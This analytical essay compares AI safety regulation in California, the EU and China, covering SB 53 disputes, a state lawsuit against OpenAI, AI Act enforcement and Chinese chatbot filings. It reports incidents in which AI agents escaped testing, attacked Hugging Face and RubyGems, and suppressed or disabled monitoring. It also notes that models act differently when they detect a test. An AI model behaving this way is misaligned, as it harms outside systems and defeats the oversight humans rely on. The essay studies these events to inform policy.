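Johnston's group, the Midas Project, made the February accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its internal system for rating dangerous abilities. Nolan reported that it was the first model to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that a "high" rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It called the framework's original wording ambiguous.

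OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always meant. But a promise does little to restrain a developer that can settle an ambiguity in its own favour at release. A court could decide which reading was more reasonable, though only if the attorney general brought a case.

The September accusation leaves less room for argument about wording. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, and committed in it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, to GPT-5.6 itself in July or to GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three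 breaches of the law during the year.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the older Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the Governance Framework set out how its practices fit specific regulations. It had assessed the new models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical".

So the missing cyber tier may be little more than a labeling omission. The gap on loss of control is more serious because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of it. If that is right, OpenAI promised regulators an assessment that its main safety process didn't produce. Loss of control is also the kind of failure that let OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face in July.

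SB 53 lets anyone make this comparison online, which is a real achievement. Before 2026, no law specifically required a company to follow its own safety framework. But even if a court found three violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would pay $3 million. It could also avoid the same accusation in future by publishing three tiers with a paragraph of explanation, or by deleting the tiers from its framework.

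### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

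A developer can therefore lose control of a model without having to report it, as long as nobody gets hurt and the model's behaviour doesn't meet the conditions on deception. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the deception category was probably the only one that could have applied. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that break out of a test environment are deceiving the company that built it. According to Mission Local, a California official said at the August hearing that the incident had not met the threshold.

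By November, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the company reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. But the state got the number through an investigation that followed a public scandal, and the law's definition probably would not have required OpenAI to report most of the cases.

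Another case seems closer to the definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether OpenAI had to report this to the state depends on whether the agents used deception and how much the risk rose. The public can't find out what OpenAI told the Office of Emergency Services, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

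*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company called on the state in late August to strengthen SB 53 by adding rules. A developer might do this because it wants its rivals to bear the same costs, or because it wants goodwill while it is under investigation. The request came about ten days before the legislative session ended, so it had little chance of producing a new law that year.

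### California goes to court under older laws

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, about seven weeks after serving his subpoena. The cover page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal grounds: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which is part of a civil code that dates from 1872. The cover page doesn't cite SB 53, and the complaint's introduction doesn't mention it.

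SB 53 could still matter, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the state's main argument doesn't depend on it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models while testing them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

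The remedies may help to explain this choice. Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask for a civil penalty. In this suit, he is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation and each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted only the 80 losses of control and the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. In 2022, however, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $300 million against Johnson & Johnson, under the law used in this suit and a related statute, by counting each misleading marketing communication as a violation.

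The misleading-statements claim has the same weakness as SB 53, because it holds OpenAI to what OpenAI itself said. Bonta cites the company's assurances that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, and alleges that it did not follow its internal policies. A developer that had given no such assurances would be harder to sue on this ground.

Under public nuisance law, California has to show that unsafe testing harms a considerable number of people, and it argues that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. If a court agrees, developers will owe the public some level of safety whatever their frameworks promise, a duty that SB 53 doesn't clearly impose. However, a judge would have to decide after the event what counts as adequate containment, with no technical standard to apply. California's courts have also been inconsistent about extending nuisance law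 to whole industries. An appeals court applied it to makers of lead paint in 2017, while a trial judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers in 2021.

OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The objection to being singled out is somewhat persuasive as a complaint about fairness, but weaker as an answer to the nuisance claim, because a practice can be dangerous even if competitors share it.

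Four advocacy groups had sued five developers a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the groups have to use a general law. Penalties would also be of little use after the kind of catastrophe the groups cite. They quote Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company warns that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

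Officials elsewhere have also turned to general laws. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (City & State PA, 2026). Bonta's choice to rely on general laws is more telling because California, unlike most states, has a frontier AI law he could have cited.

This doesn't necessarily mean that SB 53 has failed. Bonta may have left the law out of his lawsuit because the July attack wasn't a reportable incident, because he preferred an injunction to a few million dollars, or because he plans to use it later. When it announced the subpoena, the California Department of Justice described a broader effort to monitor the industry's compliance with state laws. But the absence of the risk tiers had been public for two months when he sued. If developers come to believe that the state won't act even on a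 gap visible on a website, they have less reason to worry about hidden ones.

No court has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI hasn't settled. SB 53 also remains in its original form.

### Models, uses or companies

The July attack involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, which bears on an older argument about what AI rules should apply to. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered models because of their size, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. On that view, a hospital's diagnostic system deserves more attention than a large model that drafts emails.

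In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules on the most serious risks should target frontier AI companies rather than particular uses of AI. Rules on uses put the burden on hospitals, banks and other customers, who usually know less about a model than its developer does. They also come too late for dangers that arise before anyone uses the model, such as a thief copying its weights.

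Ball and Ramakrishnan see another problem with rules triggered by a model's training compute. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes a worse one as developers find ways to get more ability from the same amount of training. A single threshold can soon cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Much of the risk also comes from company-wide practices, such as how a company guards its secrets, what it lets its AI agents do internally and whether its staff can object. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest a trigger based on the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. A regulator would then oversee the company as a whole, much as a financial regulator supervises a bank instead of approving each loan.

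The main difficulty is that a rule for companies that spend heavily would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying techniques that larger rivals paid to discover. Even with a rule for companies, someone still has to examine particular models to decide whether they can help make a weapon.

SB 53 mixes the approaches. Training compute determines who is a frontier developer, revenue determines which of them have heavier duties, and the framework covers the company's internal use of its models as well as its products. Revenue is an odd choice because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a leading model without having to publish a framework. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company.

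The Hugging Face attack supports Ball and Ramakrishnan on one point, because a rule that applied only to a model's release or use by customers would not have covered it. But SB 53 already applied to OpenAI as a company and covered internal use. The attack fell outside the reporting duty because of how legislators had defined an incident, and a different trigger for the law as a whole wouldn't have changed that.

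### What the state can verify

SB 53's supporters describe its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench the wrong policy, while a late one leaves people exposed. The state therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and uses that evidence to decide what to do next. On this account, judging SB 53 only by whether it has made a model safer in its first year would be a mistake, because the law is also meant to help governments write better laws later.

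This is a fair defence if the evidence is good. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also aim to guide the state on how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort that information. These choices will largely determine whether the state can tell a careful assessment from a hasty one.

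Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct stake in its findings. Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, at OpenAI. These moves show that the state and the companies are recruiting from the same small group of experts, though they don't discredit the contributors' analysis.

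California can currently compare a developer's documents with one another and listen to whistleblowers. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. But SB 53 doesn't let officials enter a company, run their own tests on an unreleased model or demand the raw results behind a summary. They need an investigation to do those things, and the company can resist it.

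Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a small amount of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will keep sharing information.

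## What can a regulator do once it may inspect a model?

The European Commission has several powers that California lacks. It can require documents from a developer, test a model with the same access as the developer's own staff, demand better safeguards and, at the extreme, make the developer take the model off the EU market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest, the request for information.

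### What the AI Act requires of developers

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission says they must write technical documentation for businesses that build on the model and for authorities that ask for it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content. Companies based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

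Article 55 adds safety duties for models "with systemic risk", meaning models that are very capable or that have a significant effect on the EU market for other reasons. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. These duties apply even to models released under an open-source licence.

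Under Article 55, as under SB 53, developers mostly choose their own tests and safeguards. But the Commission can run its own tests on a model and reach a different conclusion from the developer's. It could find that a developer's safeguards fall short of the Act even if the developer did everything it promised in its own framework.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness notes. The extra time makes little difference for frontier developers, who replace their models every few months.

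### From a letter to a withdrawal

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess whether a company complies, or at the reasoned request of the Act's scientific panel | Documents and any other necessary information, by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model |
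| Measures (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate | Compliance, better safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | When a company breaks the rules intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it hasn't first asked for documents. A typical reason is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

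The order matters more when the European Commission wants better safeguards, because it apparently has to test a model before it can demand them. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative, but not with Article 55, which covers systemic risk. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated" concern, so an unconvincing safety report doesn't seem to be enough. It could instead fine the developer for breaching Article 55 or ask it to withdraw the model, but those are much harsher steps. If its AI Office can't evaluate models well, the Commission therefore loses one of the milder sanctions that Braithwaite thought a regulator needs.

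The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Its rules of procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, let it order interim measures before it opens a formal case. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the evidence at first sight points to a breach. This partly answers the objection that gradual escalation is too slow to prevent a catastrophe, but only if the Commission learns of the danger in time.

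A fine takes longer. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, but the total can't exceed ten years, by which time the model will be obsolete.

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) sets the same maximum fine for a company that ignores a request, answers it misleadingly or refuses access to a model. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable fine for a developer that responds to his questions with blog posts.

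### Testing with the developer's own access

The developer described earlier gave its model a multiple-choice test over a weekend and left the refusals on. An official who only compared documents couldn't see how weak the test was, but an evaluator with access to the model could repeat it properly. The July rules allow the Commission to ask for access to the model's weights, its source code, and the computers that run it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

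The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could see which questions they asked and train its next model to do well on those. Even without logging, models sometimes behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, but evaluators who can examine a model's internal workings may have a better chance of noticing this.

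If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert on these grounds. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of these people have worked for developers, so applying the criteria strictly could leave the Commission with very few candidates.

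Even a good evaluation would explain only part of the Hugging Face attack, which was also a failure of containment and monitoring at OpenAI. Mondaq lists interviews and inspections of premises among the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems, such as a chatbot made by the company that built the underlying model, but mentions no such powers over the models themselves. So the Commission would probably have to rely mainly on written questions to find out whether OpenAI's staff missed signs that agents had escaped.

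### The Code of Practice as a bargain

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice provides more detail, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and others. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs and follows the Code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

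When the code came out in July 2025, Commissioner Virkkunen promised signatories "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", ASIS International reported. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Commission has also said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but has to prove its compliance another way.

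In return, the Commission gets promises that are more specific than the Act's requirements. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches that their models cause directly or indirectly, and to test models in ways that bring out their full abilities. The code also provides for external evaluators. Virkkunen has described the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act itself, but the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) ties these evaluations to the code. If the duty comes only from the code, the Commission will find it harder to enforce against a company that hasn't signed.

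Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

Meta has faced no visible penalty for refusing to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that may soon face formal proceedings, both signed in full. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also named Meta and Google DeepMind when she told the scientific panel in October about companies that had lost control of agents. The Commission may have chosen OpenAI and Anthropic because their incidents were more serious or because they disclosed more. It may also have asked Meta tougher questions in private, since it did not publish a list of the companies it wrote to in August.

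Signing the code would benefit a company more if refusing led to closer scrutiny. Otherwise, a company that signs makes extra promises in return for a predictable procedure, which may still be worthwhile. Safety commitments that a company already meets require little extra work, and its lawyers can point to a text that the Commission has approved. That may explain why xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the other two.

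### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Office had sent them to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

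Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, including how developers use external evaluators and monitor their models after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Outsiders could easily see that the summaries were missing, but the answers on safety are harder to check. The AI Office receives only the company's own description of its practices and would need an evaluation, a whistleblower or another source to test it.

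The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which might suggest that companies could ignore them. In the rules for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, "simple request" is a technical term for a request that a company doesn't have to answer, although the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete answer.

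The European Commission's Article 91, which applies to models, makes no such distinction. It says that the company "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so, so a developer that treated an answer as optional because of the title would be taking a considerable risk. The Commission does need a formal decision to get access to a model.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies the Commission had questioned. The AI Office was still analysing their replies when it sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November, ECO reported. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and how Europe was affected. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new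 models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, a developer could answer every question honestly without knowing what its agents had done.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had announced no evaluation of a model, no order to change or withdraw one, and no fine.

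### Which incidents a developer must report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but it isn't clear that the Act required it to. Article 55 makes developers report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and the Act defines these as events that lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
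- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI, a research organisation, explains that this list fits badly because legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but didn't adapt the definition of a serious incident. Only harm to property could plausibly cover the July attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, a model could break into a company's servers without causing a reportable incident.

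The Commission has tried to fill this gap in its guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model" as serious incidents. One of its examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. LawAI supports this reading because the reporting duty exists to tell regulators about systemic risks, and EU courts consider both a rule's wording and its purpose.

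But the guidelines don't bind the courts. A company facing a large fine could argue that legislators left cyberattacks off their list, and that a regulator shouldn't punish anyone for breaching its own extension of that list. This argument would be weaker coming from OpenAI, which signed a code that mentions cybersecurity breaches, than from Meta, which didn't sign it.

The other difficulty is that OpenAI was still testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

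LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was probably enough to trigger the duty to report. If so, OpenAI also had to describe the internal model's part, because a report that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the relevant information. If the internal model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. It seems odd for the duty to depend on whether a second, less important model had gone on sale a few days earlier.

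Some writers whom LawAI cites think the release date matters less, because the Act's duties already bind a developer while it builds a model for the EU market, although the Commission can't enforce them until the model goes on sale. Their reading still wouldn't cover a model that a company keeps for itself. In the Commission's view, the rules would apply to such a model if it escaped and affected the EU market, but no court has tested this.

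OpenAI's conduct suggests the uncertainty matters. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a software library for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office. It hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The company may have read the duty narrowly or decided case by case what to volunteer.

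The Commission may be able to avoid the argument about reporting. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the attacks could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce the risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. Such a case wouldn't depend on the definition of a serious incident, though the companies could still invoke the exemption for research. They could also point out that the July attack took place before the Commission had the power to fine anyone.

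LawAI wants the AI Office to clarify the definition and say whether it covers near misses. It also suggests rewarding developers that report everything. Aviation authorities protect people from sanctions when they report incidents, and the AI Office could adopt a softer version by treating such developers as acting in good faith and focusing on monitoring them. The code already says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

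The planned proceedings make this more delicate, because they would target companies that reported some of their incidents. The Commission could reduce the damage by focusing on weak risk assessments and on incidents that a company kept quiet about, and by being more lenient with companies that report promptly.

### Who would do the testing

A right to examine a model's weights is of little use without staff who know how to analyze them. The AI Office's safety team has 38 people, which would be fewer than five for each of the eight companies named above as signatories or refusers, even if the team did nothing but supervise them. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff to help with enforcement, but the EU still has to approve the money in its 2027 budget.

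Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so it is likely to favour a high number. Still, its target is more than twice the current size of the AI safety and compliance teams combined. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another advocacy group, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

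The AI Office can hire some of the expertise it lacks. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance with AI safety, including evaluating AI agents, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. But in June 2026, less than two months before its powers took effect, the AI Office was still asking experts how to decide who is qualified and independent enough to evaluate models under the code.

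Until it can do its own testing, the AI Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. In November, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned EU leaders, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Developers must even notify the Commission themselves when they are building a model with systemic risk. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities may not follow the safety duties at all.

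The AI Office has opened some ways to learn about problems that don't depend on the developers' honesty. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a way for businesses that build on a model to complain about its developer. These businesses could be useful informants because they work with the model every day, but they mostly see the finished product and would know little about an accident in a developer's laboratory.

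### Pressure from Washington

Most of the companies that the AI Office supervises are American, so every large fine risks a dispute with the United States. In July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

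If the United States retaliated with tariffs, carmakers and farmers in Europe could lose far more than the Commission would collect in fines. They have no part in the dispute over AI, but they can lobby their own governments, which can press the Commission to be lenient. An AI company facing a fine may therefore expect help from both the United States and Europe, which makes punishment less likely and weakens one of the company's reasons to comply.

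There is no public evidence that Trump's threats have stopped a case under the AI Act. The Google fine shows that the Commission is willing to punish an American company despite his long hostility to EU tech rules, and Bloomberg's report suggests that it may soon act against two more. The US midterm elections may also have weakened his position. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, and that Brussels now sees a better chance of a global agreement. But Trump is still president, and his threats could affect which remedy the Commission chooses. It could accept promises from OpenAI and Anthropic and make them legally binding, which would be easier to defend in Washington than a fine.

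### The case for talking first

The European Commission's explanation for its slow start, which doesn't involve Trump, is that technical compliance dialogues with developers are its "first tool of choice" and that it may use its powers where these talks aren't sufficient. It has held the dialogues since 2025 to clarify what the rules require and to get developers to assess and reduce risks better. It told companies that the talks would continue after 2 August and might become more intensive.

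This approach has many advantages for a small regulator in a fast-moving field. An engineer can explain in an hour what a written answer might obscure, and a developer can fix a weak test long before the Commission could finish a case about it. If a regulator starts with a fine, the company may send every later conversation through its lawyers. The Commission's power to demand access helps even if the Commission never uses it, because it gives developers a reason to offer access. Before August, any such access was voluntary. Agence Europe reported, for example, that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

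Outsiders can't tell whether this approach works, because the talks are private and the Commission hasn't shown which safeguards they changed. The talks had been going on for months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They may have prevented other incidents, but they evidently didn't lead OpenAI to contain its agents properly.

Virkkunen has set a stricter standard than the Commission has so far enforced. She said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September after giving it the highest rating for cyber risk, and the Commission hasn't announced any restriction on it. A high rating doesn't prove that the released version is dangerous, because safeguards may block the worst uses. The EU created the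 power to evaluate models for checking questions like this.

Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. That period ends in early February 2027, so formal proceedings in December or January would still fall within it.

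## Does requiring permission before launch work, and what do Chinese firms get for accepting it?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September without asking the European Commission for permission. If the Commission thinks the model is too dangerous, it has to gather evidence and act while customers are using it. Under a licensing rule, OpenAI would have had to wait until an authority approved the release. The EU, California and New York don't require such approval. China has required something close to it since August 2023 for public AI services that could influence public opinion.

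### What a licence changes

A regulator that issues licences can wait for the company to make its case, and the company earns nothing from the model in the meantime. If the regulator relied on fines instead, it would have to find a breach and prove it.

In the earlier example, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could expect to pay only $30 million in fines for a weak safeguard. If its new model would bring in $100 million a month, a licensing authority could cost it more than those fines by delaying approval for ten days, without accusing it of anything. The authority still has to find companies that launch without a licence, but this is much easier than finding a weak safeguard.

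Licensing also has drawbacks. Suppose 100 safe models and 5 dangerous ones come up for approval, and a test stops 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The authority would block four dangerous models and ten safe ones, and let one dangerous model through. Whether that is a good result depends on how much harm the four would have done and how much the public loses by waiting for the ten. Officials may not weigh these losses fairly, because they may lose their jobs if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but few people will blame them if a useful model arrives six months late. Critics of drug approval have long made this complaint.

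Large companies can afford an application more easily than small ones. If an application costs $2 million to prepare, the company in the example spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends 20%. The large company may therefore come to favour the licence requirement, as theories of regulatory capture predict.

The worst safety problem is that an authority can only judge models on what it knows how to test. If its test is unrelated to the danger, it will stop dangerous models no more often than safe ones, and the public may trust approved models more than it should.

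### A chatbot goes through the Chinese system

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs the Chinese procedure from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers held between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, and the procedure kept changing.

China's main rules on generative AI services, the Interim Measures, require a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials seem to read this phrase broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products for businesses. A company that uses a model only for its own research doesn't need to file.

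A company usually starts with an older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. China introduced it in 2022 for algorithms that recommend videos and news, and let companies register up to ten working days after launching a service. To offer a chatbot to the public, the company must then complete a second, much harder filing, which officials began requiring before any law described it. The company submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own security assessment.

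A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to do the assessment. It lists 31 risks, and the company must write at least 2,000 test questions about them. The company then puts at least 1,000 of these to the model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer are often on sensitive subjects such as history or religion. When tested on at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

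The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. But the 90% threshold is an average, so if the company spread its questions evenly over the 31 risks, a model could fail every question about three of them and still pass with just over 90%.

However, officials don't have to rely on the company's own results, because the company gives test accounts for the unreleased chatbot to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices test the model themselves, others that these offices only pass the documents to the central CAC, and others that outside agencies do the testing. If the chatbot's answers don't satisfy the CAC, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail but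 may be stuck in this cycle for a long time.

After approval, the CAC adds the chatbot to its public list and gives it a filing number. The company must show the model's name and number prominently in the app or on the product page, so an app store or a customer can check them. App stores are a useful place to enforce the rules because most people get their apps there. In the summer of 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. The CAC also seems to stay in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

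According to the latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications, which use a model that someone else has already filed, had completed a simpler registration with local offices. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures don't measure how many models or AI companies China has.

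The list has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that companies completed 446 filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748. They completed another 497 in the first ten months of 2026, including 133 in September and October, or more than two a day. At that rate, the CAC could ask a chatbot several hundred questions, but it probably couldn't give many models the kind of month-long examination by biologists described earlier.

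### Registration or licence?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang concludes that China's pre-launch approval system has become fairly light. Lawyers told her in December 2023 that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with a local CAC office, instead of obtaining a licence before launch. She notes that the CAC approved 11 companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. In her view, the requirement hasn't significantly impeded the large developers.

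Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Bit Wise quotes him as writing that regulators turned registration into something more like licensing by "withholding their official acceptance" until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise described test accounts and repeated rounds of adjustment, which supports Sheehan's view. Those interviews took place several months after Zhang's.

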